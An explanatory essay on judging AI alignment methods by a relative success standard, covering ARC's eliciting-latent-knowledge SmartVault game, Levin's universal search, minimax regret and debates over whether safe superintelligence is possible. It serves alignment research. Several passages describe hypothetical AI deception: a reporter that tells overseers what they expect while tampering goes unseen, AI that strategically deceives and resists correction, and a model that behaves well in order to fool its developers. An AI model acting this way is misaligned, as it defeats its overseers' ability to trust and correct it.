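# Relative success standards for AI alignment and the possibility that safe superintelligence is impossible

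## What does it mean to require a method to work whenever any method could?

AI alignment is research on making artificial intelligence systems act as their developers intend. Much of it concerns superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, because people might be unable to check or correct such a system once it acted against them. An alignment method is a procedure for building or training an AI so that it does not act against its developers' basic intentions. Researchers have proposed many such methods. Because nobody can yet test one on a superintelligence, researchers have to judge proposals partly by argument, which requires some view of what a good enough method would have to do.

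The simplest requirement is an absolute standard, under which the method must be safe, with no allowance for situations in which every method fails. *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* uses roughly this kind of standard. It defines solving the problem as building the dangerous kind of superintelligent AI while avoiding a bad form of AI takeover, so a bad takeover would count as failure even if no method could have prevented it.

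A relative standard requires a method to be safe only in situations where at least one method would be safe. As a rough analogy, a chess player who wins from every position that anyone could have won from meets a relative standard, but will still lose some games from hopeless positions. In alignment, a "situation" includes anything that affects whether a method works, such as what neural networks learn from training and how they behave in circumstances they didn't encounter in training. A feasible world is a way things might be in which at least one available method produces a safe superintelligence. In an infeasible world, every available method fails, so the relative standard requires nothing.

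Deciding not to build the system does not count as a method here, or every world would be feasible. Many researchers also want a method to be competitive, meaning that the resulting AI is nearly as capable and cheap as one that others could build without the method. They worry that developers will otherwise skip it.

Both standards call for worst-case reasoning, which judges a method by the worst circumstances it might meet, regardless of how well it does on average. Many alignment researchers work differently. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) observe that every alignment technique has failure modes, conditions under which it has a non-negligible chance of not providing safety. They say the community has increasingly responded with "defense in depth", layering several imperfect techniques in the hope that they do not all fail together.

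### One round of the builder-breaker game

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group that works on alignment theory, gives a detailed example of worst-case reasoning. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe their research as a game between a builder, who proposes a training strategy, and a breaker, who describes a case where the strategy fails. They apply this builder-breaker method to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which is how to train an AI to report what it has worked out about the world when people cannot check the answer themselves.

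Their toy case is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that protects a diamond from thieves. The controls are too complicated for people, so an AI operates them. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the footage it expects to follow. People rate predicted footage, a model learns to imitate their ratings, and the system searches for actions whose predicted footage would rate well. Some action sequences swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, so that the footage still looks fine. The predictor probably couldn't forecast that footage correctly without registering the tampering in its internal calculations, so the system contains information that the people supervising it lack.

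The natural remedy is for developers to add a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. The game is about how to train the reporter to answer honestly.

The builder first proposes training the reporter on cases that people can judge with confidence, such as those where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious, in the hope that it will also answer honestly in harder cases. The breaker then describes a test case in which the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a network of variables whose links show how the probability of each depends on others, while people reason with a different Bayes net.

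Next, the builder must describe the reporter they hope to get. They want a direct translator, which converts the predictor's variables into human ones. For example, if the predictor tracks what occupies each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's coordinates and picks the human category that fits, such as "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack". The breaker replies that the same training could instead produce a human simulator, which doesn't use the predictor's information about the diamond. It computes what a person would conclude from the footage and the actions, and gives that as its answer.

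The translator and the simulator give identical answers on the training cases, because people judge those cases correctly. Training rewards agreement with the human labels, so it cannot separate the two. If the labels contain mistakes, the simulator reproduces them and scores better. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains for general readers that even a flawless set of training answers does not favour a model that tells the truth over one that says whatever the questioner believes is true. The two give different answers once a stronger AI finds tampering that would fool a person. The translator then reports that the diamond is missing, while the simulator reports that all is well, so a search that relies on the simulator again favours plans that deceive the camera.

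The builder can now only argue that the breaker's scenario is implausible, since real neural networks surely do not run one tidy Bayes net. Christiano and colleagues agree, but they count the case anyway because it is neither logically inconsistent nor physically impossible. The strategy is "not allowed to fail" there, however unlikely the case is. For a case to count, though, the model must understand the question, its answer must be unambiguously wrong, and the model must in some sense know better. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of "know" and rely on human judgement, which they think is good enough while the failures are this blatant.

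*Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (Demski, 2022) defends the game and points out that it also works with probabilities, if the builder claims only that failure is unlikely and states the assumptions behind that claim. A commenter there objects that in practice the game pushes researchers to assume one speculative danger after another until they are exploring a tiny, contorted part of the solution space. In the commenter's example, developers reward an AI for approaching a diamond. Whether the AI ends up pursuing diamonds or the reward signal depends on details of training that experiments could investigate, yet people tend to hear the breaker's "it might pursue the signal" as "this approach won't work". The warning seems fair, because a counterexample in this game shows that a method can fail in some describable case, but not how likely that case is.

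The SmartVault counterexample bears directly on the relative standard because it describes what success would look like in the case where the strategy fails. The rules require the builder to describe an honest reporter for that case, and the direct translator is one, so nothing about the case seems to force a reporter to lie. This doesn't show that some method would work there, since a good reporter can exist even if nobody has a training procedure that finds it. Christiano and colleagues also concede that they cannot say precisely what the translator's conversions should be, or why such conversions should exist in general.

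An objection of that form gives the builder something to work on. In the next round, the builder has a human operate the vault, try to fool other humans, and then label the footage truthfully. Suppose a person could think of a hundred software flaws in the camera if they went looking. The operator exploits flaw 9, but an observer considers only flaws 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer now gives wrong answers during training, so the original counterexample no longer works. The breaker then proposes a reporter that simulates a more diligent observer who checks all hundred flaws. That reporter would pass the training but still miss tampering that no human could have thought of.

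### Objections that would defeat every method

Suppose the breaker had instead objected that any sufficiently clever system might deceive any test. That could be true, but it would apply to the builder's first strategy, the repaired one, and any rival that relied on testing. The broader claim that any sufficiently clever system might find a way around any safeguard is a universal objection, meaning that it would defeat every alignment method if it were sound.

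The objection that safe superintelligence may be impossible doesn't help a reviewer choose which of two proposals to pursue, because it counts equally against both. Unlike flaw 9, it also doesn't identify anything the builder could change. The reviewer may therefore reasonably decline to hold it against one proposal in particular. This doesn't answer the objection, which may still be a good reason to think that both proposals will end badly.

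Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, ran into this difficulty when he tried to apply Christiano's approach. In the comments on Christiano's *My research methodology* (2021), he writes that his main worry about AI is that developers cannot fully control what patterns of thought an algorithm learns or how these will behave in new circumstances, and that "you could always apply that" to any proposal. Christiano replies that he wants a story that ends with something bad happening, which this worry does not yet provide. He tests such a story by filling in details, including which model the training produced and why it would kill people in some new situation after performing well in training. He then tries to refute the story, for example by showing that some harmless model would have scored even better or been easier to learn. He drops the story if the details start to contradict each other,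 and treats the method as broken if they keep fitting together.

Shah was not fully satisfied, because he thought his own story was already plausible enough and that telling a concrete counterexample from a universal worry took intuitions he did not share. Christiano agreed that the procedure involves discretion, since nobody can specify a billion parameters one at a time and at some point one has to stop and call the story plausible enough. The distinction is therefore partly a matter of taste.

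Some very broad objections do have content. Another commenter on *My research methodology* objects to every competitive scheme that relies on helper models, which are AI systems that help build or check other AI systems. Suppose no model is both capable enough to be a useful helper and weak enough that people could trust it, or catch it misbehaving in time, without a further helper. Then any such scheme will at some point train a dangerous helper with nothing in place to contain it. The commenter draws an analogy to evolution: the first mammal was weak enough but not useful, humans are perhaps useful but not weak enough, and no species in between seems to have been both. Whether or not the analogy holds, this is a specific claim about what kinds of model exist, and it could be investigated. The discussion of *You won’t solve alignment without agent foundations* includes an even broader objection.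 Asked which proposals the problems rule out, one participant names any proposal without explicit reasons to expect exactly an aligned system, and adds that this covers every specific training proposal they know of.

A broad objection can still be a good one. Demski thinks that a good breaker should look for counterexamples that rule out as many similar proposals as possible, and regards the human simulator as one member of a very common class, in which the AI learns to model the process that gives it feedback and then acts to get good feedback from it. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a smaller example, in which two contest entries that penalised suspicious reporters in similar ways both failed against a reporter that obfuscates its bad behaviour. An objection may defeat a single proposal, a family of proposals, or every proposal. The relative standard treats the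 last kind differently, because only an objection to every proposal leaves the reviewer with no better method to prefer.

### Where the standard comes from

This report reconstructs the relative standard from published ideas. None of the closest sources adopts it as a rule in the words used here.

In an early account of Christiano's programme, the alignment researcher Jessica Taylor writes that he believes almost every technical problem either has a solution or is impossible for a good reason. In statistical prediction, for example, one can often guarantee good performance if a model's future inputs resemble its training data. If they are recognisably different, there is a basic obstruction, because nothing in the data distinguishes a model that will perform well on them from one that won't. For alignment, the idea is to take an arbitrary AI technique that makes systems capable for some reason,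 and either build an aligned system that is capable for the same reason or find a fundamental obstruction to doing so.

In his comments on that account, Christiano explained that he wanted more than a single aligned AI. He wanted a recipe for each research programme that might produce powerful AI. The recipe would take the programme's intermediate products, such as its hardware and training algorithms, and produce a well-behaved AI that could compete with the programme's own. The extra work should grow more slowly than the work that went into the programme. He expected such recipes to exist for some programmes and to be demonstrably hopeless for others, which he thought people should handle with care. He named one possible obstruction, which was systems that model human judgement, say of what makes a good translation, and then search for the output that the model rates highest.

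Wei Dai, a frequent critic of the programme, replied that an argument against aligning one design would not show that aligned AI in general must lose out, because people would assume that some other design would work. Christiano agreed. He said such an argument would at most convince others that a particular line of research was dangerous, but he thought that was enough to be useful. His programme therefore differs from the relative standard, because his obstructions apply to one technique at a time, while an infeasible world is one in which every available method fails.

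Taylor's *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda* (2017) summarises the approach as looking at a system that would do something bad and creating an equally powerful one that does something good. Christiano replied that he mostly agreed with this description, and that he saw alignment as a first line of defence or a complement to measures such as regulation.

The rule Christiano eventually published is stricter than the relative standard. In *My research methodology* he rejects a proposed algorithm if he can tell any plausible story in which it is uncompetitive or "egregiously misaligned", meaning that the AI strategically deceives people and resists correction. Shah restates the goal as finding one proposal that is safe in all plausible worlds. The relative standard would require safety only in those plausible worlds where some proposal is safe. Without that restriction, a single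 plausible world in which every method fails is enough to reject every method. Christiano allows that this "may just be an impossible task". Even if no single method covers every plausible world, some method might still work in ours.

His practice comes closer to the relative standard when all his algorithms look doomed. He then re-examines the stories in which they fail. If those stories conflict with something he is willing to take for granted, he may add an assumption about the world that he thinks makes alignment possible, and discard the stories that violate it. This excludes some of the worlds in which nothing would work, but the assumption is written down, so others can dispute it. In the discussion of *Implications of automated ontology identification*, a participant similarly defines the desired algorithm as one that "only has to work if" the predictor's intermediate results are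 close enough to what is needed. That condition concerns a property of the system, which one could try to check.

The bare form of the relative standard has also come up in discussion of ELK. One contributor mentioned, but did not favor, requiring a solution to work only in cases where a solution is possible. If a case turned out to be impossible, they preferred to refine the problem statement explicitly rather than narrow it implicitly.

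## Can a method meet this standard and still end in catastrophe?

A method can meet the relative standard perfectly and still produce a catastrophe if our world is infeasible, meaning that every available method fails in it. How likely this is depends on the probability that our world is feasible, called the feasibility probability and written q.

### The two standards written out

Take a set of worlds and a set of available methods, and write S(m, w) for "method m yields a safe superintelligence in world w". A method m meets the absolute standard if

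∀w S(m, w)

which means that m is safe in every world w. It meets the relative standard if

∀w [∃m′ S(m′, w) → S(m, w)]

which means that in every world where some method m′ is safe, m is safe too.

The arrow stands for "if … then". Logicians count an if-then statement as true, or "vacuously true", whenever its first part is false. So in an infeasible world, every method satisfies the relative standard's requirement, even one designed without any care.

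Let q be the probability that our world is feasible, and let r be the probability that a given method is safe if our world is feasible. No method is safe in an infeasible world, so the overall probability that the method is safe is q × r. A method that meets the relative standard has r = 1, so it is safe with probability q.

Suppose that q is 0.7, so that out of 100 equally likely worlds, 70 are feasible and 30 are not. A method that meets the standard is safe in all 70 and fails in the other 30. If developers use it to build a superintelligence, and if an unsafe superintelligence means catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe is 30%. No other method could lower that figure, because any world where another method is safe is already among the 70. Meeting the standard is still a considerable achievement, since a method that is safe in only half of the feasible worlds would leave a 65% chance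 of catastrophe.

No method can meet the absolute standard unless q is 1. A high q means that most worlds have some safe method, but it does not guarantee that any method meets the relative standard, because the safe method could differ from world to world. Suppose that only method X is safe in 35 of the 70 feasible worlds, and only method Y in the other 35. Then neither method meets the relative standard, and developers who cannot tell the two kinds of world apart have a 35% chance of a safe outcome whichever they pick. A combined method that first runs an experiment to find out whether to use X or Y would meet the standard if the experiment was reliable and safe to run.

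The same distinction applies to published estimates. In *My research methodology*, Christiano guesses there is a 25–50% chance of finding an alignment strategy for which nobody can tell a plausible story of egregious misalignment. He wants one strategy to cover every plausible case, so his guess is not an estimate of q.

### Two readings of "if any method is safe, this one is"

The claim "if any method is safe, ours is" could apply to every world in the set or only to our world, and the two interpretations have different consequences for q.

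The claim about every world is the relative standard itself. It is consistent with all 100 worlds in the example, 70 feasible and 30 infeasible, so someone who comes to believe it has no reason to rule out any of them, and q stays at 0.7. But their confidence in the method rises to 0.7 from whatever it was before.

The claim about our world alone is weaker. It is true if the method is safe here, but also if no method is. It is false only if our world is feasible and this method fails in it. Learning that the claim is true therefore rules out some feasible worlds and no infeasible ones, which lowers q.

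If a method is safe in half of the feasible worlds, the hundred worlds divide into 35 where it is safe, 35 where it fails but some other method is safe, and 30 where every method fails. Learning that the claim holds in our world rules out the second group. Of the 65 worlds left, 35 are feasible, so q falls from 0.7 to 35/65, or about 0.54. The chance that this method is safe has risen from 0.35 to 0.54, but the chance that no method would work has also risen, from 0.30 to 0.46.

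In general, the new value of q is qr / (qr + 1 − q). Starting from q = 0.7, the results are:

| Share of feasible worlds in which the method is safe (r) | Chance that the method is safe, before | Value of q after learning the claim about our world |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.19 |

After the update, the chance that the method is safe equals the new q, because the method is safe in every remaining world where safe superintelligence is possible. The less promising the method was to begin with, the more the update lowers q. Similarly, if an expert says of a chess position that a beginner will win from it if anyone can, the most likely explanation is that the position is lost.

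These figures assume that a person learns only that the claim is true. People usually learn more than that from real evidence. If the method passes a test it could easily have failed, that is evidence that the method is safe, and therefore that our world is feasible. The fall in q applies to evidence that bears only on how the method compares with its rivals, such as an argument that whatever defeats this method in our world would also defeat the others.

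The chance of catastrophe also depends on how researchers deal with an objection that applies only to their own method. If they repair the method so that it works in the 35 worlds where it used to fail, it is safe in 70 worlds out of 100, and the chance of catastrophe is 30%. If they instead leave the method alone and discover that our world is not one of those 35, it is safe in 35 of the remaining 65 worlds, and the chance of catastrophe is 46%. Only universal objections remain in either case, so a reviewer who looked only at the list of surviving objections could not tell the two situations apart.

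### Levin's universal search

Computer science has a proven example of something that meets a relative standard while the absolute question remains open. It concerns problems whose answers are easy to check but seem hard to find, such as finding numbers in a list that add up to zero. If the list is 3, 12, −8 and 5, anyone can check that 3, 5 and −8 work. But a list of 100 numbers has about 10^30 possible selections, and nobody knows a method that is reliably much better than working through an enormous number of them.

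Whether such a method exists depends on the P versus NP problem, which is unsolved. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm can solve quickly, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which an algorithm can quickly check a proposed solution that shows the answer to be yes. If the two classes are the same, a fast algorithm exists for the selection problem and for thousands of others like it. If they differ, no fast algorithm exists for the selection problem.

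Leonid Levin showed in *Universal Sequential Search Problems* (1973) that any problem of this checkable kind has an algorithm whose running time is the best possible, apart from a constant factor and a small added term. A simple version for the selection problem works as follows.

1. Number all possible computer programs 1, 2, 3 and so on. Most of them do nothing useful.
2. In round K, run each of the programs from 1 to K on the list of numbers, for K steps each.
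3. Whenever a program outputs something, check whether it is a selection from the list that adds up to zero. If it is, report it and stop. Otherwise discard it.
4. Go on to round K + 1.

Suppose program number M would find a correct selection in t steps. The search will have run it for that long by the end of round K, where K is the larger of M and t. Running every round up to K takes roughly K³/3 steps, plus the checking. M doesn't depend on the list's length, so if t grows only as a fixed power of that length, the search's total time does too. Levin's tighter bound comes from dividing the time unequally, so that each extra bit in a program's length halves its share. If a program ℓ bits long finds and checks an answer in time t, this version of the search finds one in about 2^ℓ × t.

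So if any program is fast at finding selections, this search is fast whenever there is a selection to find. Otherwise, it is slow. Anyone can write down the same instructions today without knowing which case is true, so the search meets the relative standard but gives no information about q. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, but largely because decades of work have not produced a fast algorithm for any of the thousands of problems where one would prove that P and NP are equal.

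The relative result was also far easier to prove. Chen and Flum, in *On Optimal Inverters*, restate it as the theorem that every algorithm computing a function has an optimal inverter, a best possible procedure for working back from an output to an input, and remark that a simple argument proves it. In a 2021 talk, *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, Levin recalls that his mentor Andrei Kolmogorov thought this notion of optimality "too abstract for the issue at hand". Kolmogorov was more interested in the other half of the work, which showed that several well-known problems are as hard as any problem of the kind, but he let Levin include the optimal search in the paper. Half a century later, Levin still writes that "we have no idea about intrinsic difficulty" of such problems.

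*My research methodology* also discusses P versus NP. Christiano allows that worst-case alignment might be as hard, though he thinks this would be surprisingly unusual for a theoretical problem. Even then he would not consider the work worthless, since research on P versus NP has at least produced explanations of why the question is so hard to settle. If he cannot find a method, he hopes to unify his failure stories into an account of why alignment might be impossible, which he counts as a second kind of "victory condition". Unlike an alignment counterpart of Levin's search, such an account would be direct evidence about q.

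### Where the parallel breaks down

Levin's search can try every program, though nearly all are useless, because correct answers can be recognised and wrong ones do no harm. Alignment researchers have neither advantage. In the SmartVault case, the honest reporter and the one that imitates human judgement pass the same checks during training. And if developers discovered that a superintelligence was unsafe only after switching it on, they might not be able to discard it and try the next candidate.

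An alignment method that meets the relative standard can produce a catastrophe if safe superintelligence is impossible. Levin's search fails less badly. When no fast algorithm exists, it takes a very long time. If no selection from the list adds up to zero, the simple version runs forever, but it never reports a false solution.

Suppose developers had a check as reliable as Levin's and could run it before a system could do any damage. With q at 0.7, they would end up with a safe superintelligence in 70 worlds out of 100. In the other 30, nothing would pass the check, so they would have no superintelligence and no catastrophe. The 30% chance of catastrophe therefore arises because safe superintelligence is infeasible in some worlds and developers go ahead without being able to tell.

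Marcus Hutter describes a variant of Levin's search that does not depend on checking answers. It solves any well-defined problem as quickly as the fastest algorithm for that problem, apart from a factor of 5 and some smaller added terms. It searches for proofs that programs are correct and proofs of how long they take, and ignores any program without a proof of correctness. An alignment counterpart would need proofs that methods are safe, which seems a lot to ask for, at least at present. Christiano writes in *My research methodology* that he does not expect a literal proof of safety even if his programme succeeds, and that the best he hopes for is convincing arguments plus some years of failed attempts to find a plausible failure story.

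The factor 2^ℓ does not grow with the input, but it can be immense. For a program of only 100 bits, about as much information as a dozen typed characters, it is around 10^30. A method that was safe whenever any method was, but had an overhead that large, would not be competitive. Levin suspects that the overhead need not be so large. He points out that human brains evolved for jumping in trees yet can prove difficult theorems, which suggests that some fairly efficient general search is possible. He calls this just a feeling and poses the formal version as an open question.

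### Minimax regret and the menu of options

Decision theorists use regret to judge choices relative to what was achievable. The regret of an act is its loss minus the loss from the best act available in the same circumstances. In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret, the rule of choosing the act whose largest possible regret is smallest. It was an alternative to plain minimax, which applies the same rule to loss instead of regret.

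This example uses invented losses: 0 for a safe superintelligence, 10 for going without superintelligence, and 100 for a catastrophe. Method A meets the relative standard, and method B never works.

| | Loss in the feasible world | Loss in the infeasible world | Largest regret, choosing between A and B | Largest regret, with not building as an option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0 | 100 | 0 | 90 |
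| Method B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Not building | 10 | 10 | – | 10 |

Plain minimax ranks the two methods equally because each has a worst loss of 100. This is a serious defect in a rule for guiding research. Suppose that developers had only method B and could run experiments that would turn it into method A. Under plain minimax, those experiments would have no value, since the worst loss would still be 100. *Minimax and the value of information* (Sadler, 2015) recounts a similar objection from Savage, who said that plain minimax could lead someone to ignore even "extensive" information and suggested minimax regret for that reason. Giovanni Parmigiani later argued that minimax regret has the same flaw, so switching to it may not fully solve the problem.

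Regret works as intended, at least in this example. Between A and B, method A has no regret in either world. In the feasible world it does as well as any method could, and in the infeasible world both methods lose 100, so choosing B would not have reduced the loss. When every method either succeeds completely or fails with the same loss, having zero regret among the methods is equivalent to meeting the relative standard.

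Adding the option of not building lowers the best available loss in the infeasible world from 100 to 10, so method A's regret there rises from 0 to 90. Not building has a regret of 10 in the feasible world and 0 in the infeasible one, which makes it the minimax-regret choice. Method A's losses are the same as before in both worlds. Its regret rose only because the comparison now includes an option that loses less in the infeasible world.

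The relative standard also depends on which methods are available, to an extreme degree. If only one method is available, it meets the standard automatically, however bad it is, because the feasible worlds are by definition the ones in which it works. A new method can also make an existing one fail the standard. Suppose researchers invent a method that is safe in 5 of the 30 infeasible worlds. Those 5 worlds become feasible and q rises to 0.75, but the method that used to meet the standard no longer does. A claim to have met the standard therefore means little without a list of the methods compared.

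Adding an option can even reverse the order of two others. Suppose a more cautious method C produces a limited system, with a loss of 40 in the feasible world, but does less damage when it fails, with a loss of 70 in the infeasible world. In a choice between A and C, the largest regret is 30 for A and 40 for C, so A ranks higher. If not building is also an option, the largest regret is 90 for A and 60 for C, so C ranks higher. Many decision theorists consider this kind of reversal a reason to reject the rule, because it seems odd that the order of A and C should depend on a third option.

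For a developer who has already committed to building, it is not obvious which of these comparisons applies. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (Halpern and Leung, 2016) examines the general form of this problem, which is that when someone makes a series of decisions, it is unclear whether the menu should include forgone opportunities, meaning options that are no longer open. If the menu excludes them, the developer should use A. Including them changes the choice to C, even though not building would have been better than either.

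Focusing on the largest regret can also hold back improvement elsewhere. In *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) study AI agents that learn by trial and error on practice levels, which an adversary generates to make the agent's regret as large as possible. Once the agent has reduced its largest regret as far as it can, the adversary keeps producing levels where no further reduction is possible. Learning then stalls, even if the agent could still improve on other levels. They observed this stagnation in their experiments and found that an algorithm for a stricter version of the objective kept learning.

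Something similar could happen with methods X and Y, each of which is safe in half of the feasible worlds. Whichever one the developers pick, its largest regret is 100, because the other would have been safe in some world where it fails. Reducing the damage that X does in infeasible worlds would not change that figure, so X would rank no higher under minimax regret. It would rank no higher under the relative standard either. Yet if q is 0.7, infeasible worlds account for 30% of the probability, and whether people can contain a method's failure there could matter a great deal.

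Savage himself later moved away from rules of this kind. In the preface to a later edition of *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) lists minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of the statistics of his day and recommends personal probability, meaning a person's own degrees of belief. Applied to alignment, his later approach would need a value for q. Minimax regret doesn't need one, but as a result, with the losses in the table, it favours not building over method A even if q is 0.999, when the expected loss from A would be 0.1 and the loss from not building would still be 10.

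## In what sense could safe superintelligence be impossible?

People who say that safe superintelligence may be impossible can mean several different things, and the value of q depends on which of them they mean. Five claims are worth separating, roughly from the strongest to the weakest:

1. No safe superintelligence could exist.
2. One could exist, but it could not stay safe.
3. One could exist and stay safe, but nobody could verify that it was safe.
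4. People could build one eventually, but not in the time they have, or not on the first try.
5. People could build one in time, but it would not be competitive.

If no safe superintelligence could exist, our world is infeasible whichever methods count as available. If none could stay safe, whether our world is infeasible depends on how long safety has to last, because a system that turns lethal after 400 years is safe by some standards but not others. If building a safe system takes more time than people have, our world is infeasible only for developers who cannot wait. If safe systems cannot compete, our world is infeasible only for developers who have ruled out uncompetitive methods, perhaps because they expect a rival to overtake them.

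Being unable to verify safety doesn't make a world infeasible, because developers could build a safe system without being able to confirm that it was safe. But it does make it hard for them to tell whether they are in a feasible world. Without proof, they must either never switch a system on or accept the risk that it is unsafe.

How much people could prove about a superintelligence's safety depends on what they try to prove. Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* argues that complete control is unattainable for five reasons, including unverifiability, and draws some of them from theorems about computation. But Haider defines complete control as full predictability of an AI's actions and total adherence to safety requirements, and safety doesn't obviously need full predictability. Someone playing a strong chess program can't predict its moves, but can predict that they will be legal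 and that the program will win.

The choice of methods can change q a great deal even among people who agree on all the facts. With invented numbers for 100 equally likely worlds:

| Methods that count as available | Worlds in which at least one is safe | q |
|---|---|---|
| Any that people could find with unlimited time and retries | 90 | 0.9 |
| Those they could find by the deadline and get right on the first try | 70 | 0.7 |
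| Only the competitive ones among these | 40 | 0.4 |

A researcher who puts q at 0.9 and a company that puts it at 0.4 may not disagree about AI, since they may be using different rows. The lower rows usually matter more to a real developer, who can't use a method that nobody will discover for a century. A government that could hold every developer back might reasonably use the first row.

### Arguments that a safe superintelligence could exist

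A single example would refute the claim that no safe superintelligence could exist. Nobody has one, so several writers have instead tried to show that one must be possible.

A forum writer known as Roko makes the most explicit attempt in *A Nonconstructive Existence Proof of Aligned Superintelligence*. The reasoning is roughly this:

1. Take a good outcome that some group of people could bring about by giving the right instructions.
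2. The group's behaviour amounts to a rule that gives an output for each possible input.
3. The possible inputs are finite in number, so a table with one row for each input could express the rule.
4. A computer circuit can implement any finite table, so some circuit would bring about the same outcome.

If the table's input were only 300 bits long, about as much information as 38 typed characters, the table would need 2^300 rows, or about 2 × 10^90, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. It exists as a mathematical object, but nobody could build it. A smaller circuit might follow the same rule, as human brains do, but the proof doesn't identify one.

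One commenter asked why such a table should count as a superintelligence, and the reply was that achieving the best possible outcome ought to be enough. That may be enough for practical purposes, but a table that reproduces what human advisers would do need not be far more capable than humans, so the proof may show only that a safe and useful machine exists. Another commenter objected that people want a process that stays good, while the proof concerns a single end state. Roko answered that the same reasoning applies to processes. This seems right, since the table could take the whole history so far as its input, though it would then need even more rows.

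The second commenter also described an unlucky world in which sufficiently advanced quantum gravity experiments destroy everything nearby, even when the experimenters have estimated the risk carefully and reasonably. A civilisation of limited intelligence might survive because it never learns to do such experiments, while a superintelligence would learn and go ahead. Roko replied that some AI would still avoid the danger. That is plausible, because an AI could just never run the experiment. But its developers would have no way of knowing that they needed this particular AI, so a safe system could exist in that world even if every method people would think to try failed.

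Another participant offered a recipe. A superintelligence would predict how desirable a sample of people would judge each achievable state of the world to be, give less weight to people who were drunk or fanatical, allow for how they would change their minds after learning more, and then search for the state with the best average. A critic replied that such a search is dangerous. Picking the childminder with the best ratio of quality to cost from 20 local candidates is fine, but a search over every possible arrangement of matter in eight cubic metres would probably find something that scored well but was terrible. The proposer had allowed for this with a penalty on uncertain predictions that grows with the size of the search. Choosing among 20 options takes just over 4 bits of selection, while the larger search takes more bits than there are atoms in a few grams of carbon. An existence proof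 leaves open whether any penalty could work for a search of that size.

A more practical argument, from Roko's *Turing Test Passing AI Implies Aligned AI*, assumes that any person could have a software copy so accurate that no test using up to 10^35 computer operations could tell the two apart by their outputs. Roko then imagines replacing the people who run the world with their copies, one at a time, starting with heads of government. If one replacement made a detectable difference to how the world turned out, the rest of the world would be a test that distinguished the copy from the person, which contradicts the assumption. So once everyone had been replaced, the copies should produce the same range of outcomes as human government would have. A second version of the argument starts from the best possible team of up to 10 billion people.

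Even if no single replacement makes a detectable difference, billions of them could, because small differences can add up. If each replacement raised the chance of a disaster by one in ten billion, ten billion of them could raise it from 0 to 1. To prevent this, the copies would have to be much more accurate than the assumption requires, or their errors would have to cancel out. The first version also sets a low standard for safety, since copies of a government that would have started a nuclear war would start one too.

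Running the copies faster would make them superintelligent, at least on some definitions. Rudnick (2019), in *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem*, argues that people could never control a superintelligence but accepts that speed alone could produce one, such as an ordinary adult whose mind runs 10,000 times faster. At that speed, a century of thought takes less than four days. A group of well-meaning people running as software at that speed seems to be a safe superintelligence. This is probably the most persuasive of the existence arguments, since it assumes only that computers can run human minds and that some group of people would use great power well.

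It is less persuasive about whether the system would stay safe. One calendar year would be 10,000 years for the people in the computer, longer than recorded history, and nobody knows what that would do to their values. The system may not be competitive either. Roko concedes that avoiding powerful AI whose reasoning nobody can follow might put developers at too great a disadvantage, and that there is no way yet to make them avoid it. But Roko considers this a better problem to have than not knowing any safe kind of AI.

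One commenter on the existence proof preferred a much shorter argument. A superintelligence is better than people at every task, and refraining from action is a task, so a superintelligence must be able to refrain. If "aligned" means only that the AI does not make things notably worse, then an AI that takes itself out of action is aligned.

This shows that a superintelligence could have the ability to do no harm, but not that developers could make it use that ability. An AI that permanently disabled itself also might no longer be a superintelligence. Even if it were, it wouldn't count as a success here, for the same reason that a decision not to build one wouldn't. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first alignment researchers, makes a similar point about safe but useless systems. He observes that a sponge is perfectly safe, but building one does not stop another company from destroying the world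 six months later.

Wei Dai thinks, without trying to prove it, that efficient aligned AIs "almost certainly exist as points in mindspace", meaning somewhere among all possible designs for minds. He concludes that researchers are unlikely to find a fundamental reason why nobody could build one. He is still more pessimistic than Christiano, and expects aligned AIs to take far more time and other resources than unaligned ones, for many messy reasons. For example, an AI that has to respect complex human values will be more complex than one that maximises something simple, so it will take more resources to design, maintain and secure.

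The discussion that followed gives an example of the kind of disadvantage he had in mind. In the example, an AI protects a group of people in a sealed place while they think for a century about what they want, gathers resources in the meantime, and then hands control to them. Christiano thought that guarding the people would be no harder than guarding the AI's own hardware. Dai disagreed, because an AI can copy itself, spread out, change its hardware and move to avoid attacks, and the people in the sealed place can't. Christiano replied that this difference would last only until the AI could run the people as software too.

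Together, these arguments make it hard to believe that no safe superintelligence could exist. But they do little to show that our world is feasible for a developer, who needs a method for finding a safe system among the unsafe ones.

### Yudkowsky's textbook from the future

Yudkowsky expects AI to kill everyone, but he does not think alignment is impossible. In a 2022 list of reasons for pessimism, he says that if people had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing all the simple ideas that work reliably in practice, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

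His example comes from neural networks, most of which used sigmoid functions for decades. Sigmoids are complicated and carry training signals poorly through many layers. Researchers eventually switched to a much simpler function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged, and it worked far better. Yudkowsky expects alignment to have similarly simple solutions, but he thinks people will have to make do with the equivalent of sigmoids.

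He thinks the difficulty is that people have to succeed on the "first critical try", the first time they operate a system that could kill everyone if it is unaligned. Engineers normally learn from failures, but nobody would be left to learn from this one. Experiments on weaker systems help only with problems that also appear in those systems, and he expects that many won't. He gives the example of an AI that deliberately behaves well to deceive its programmers. If that problem is about average in how early it appears as systems become more capable, then around half of the alignment problems of superintelligence will first appear after it does, when developers can no longer assume that a system that behaves well is aligned.

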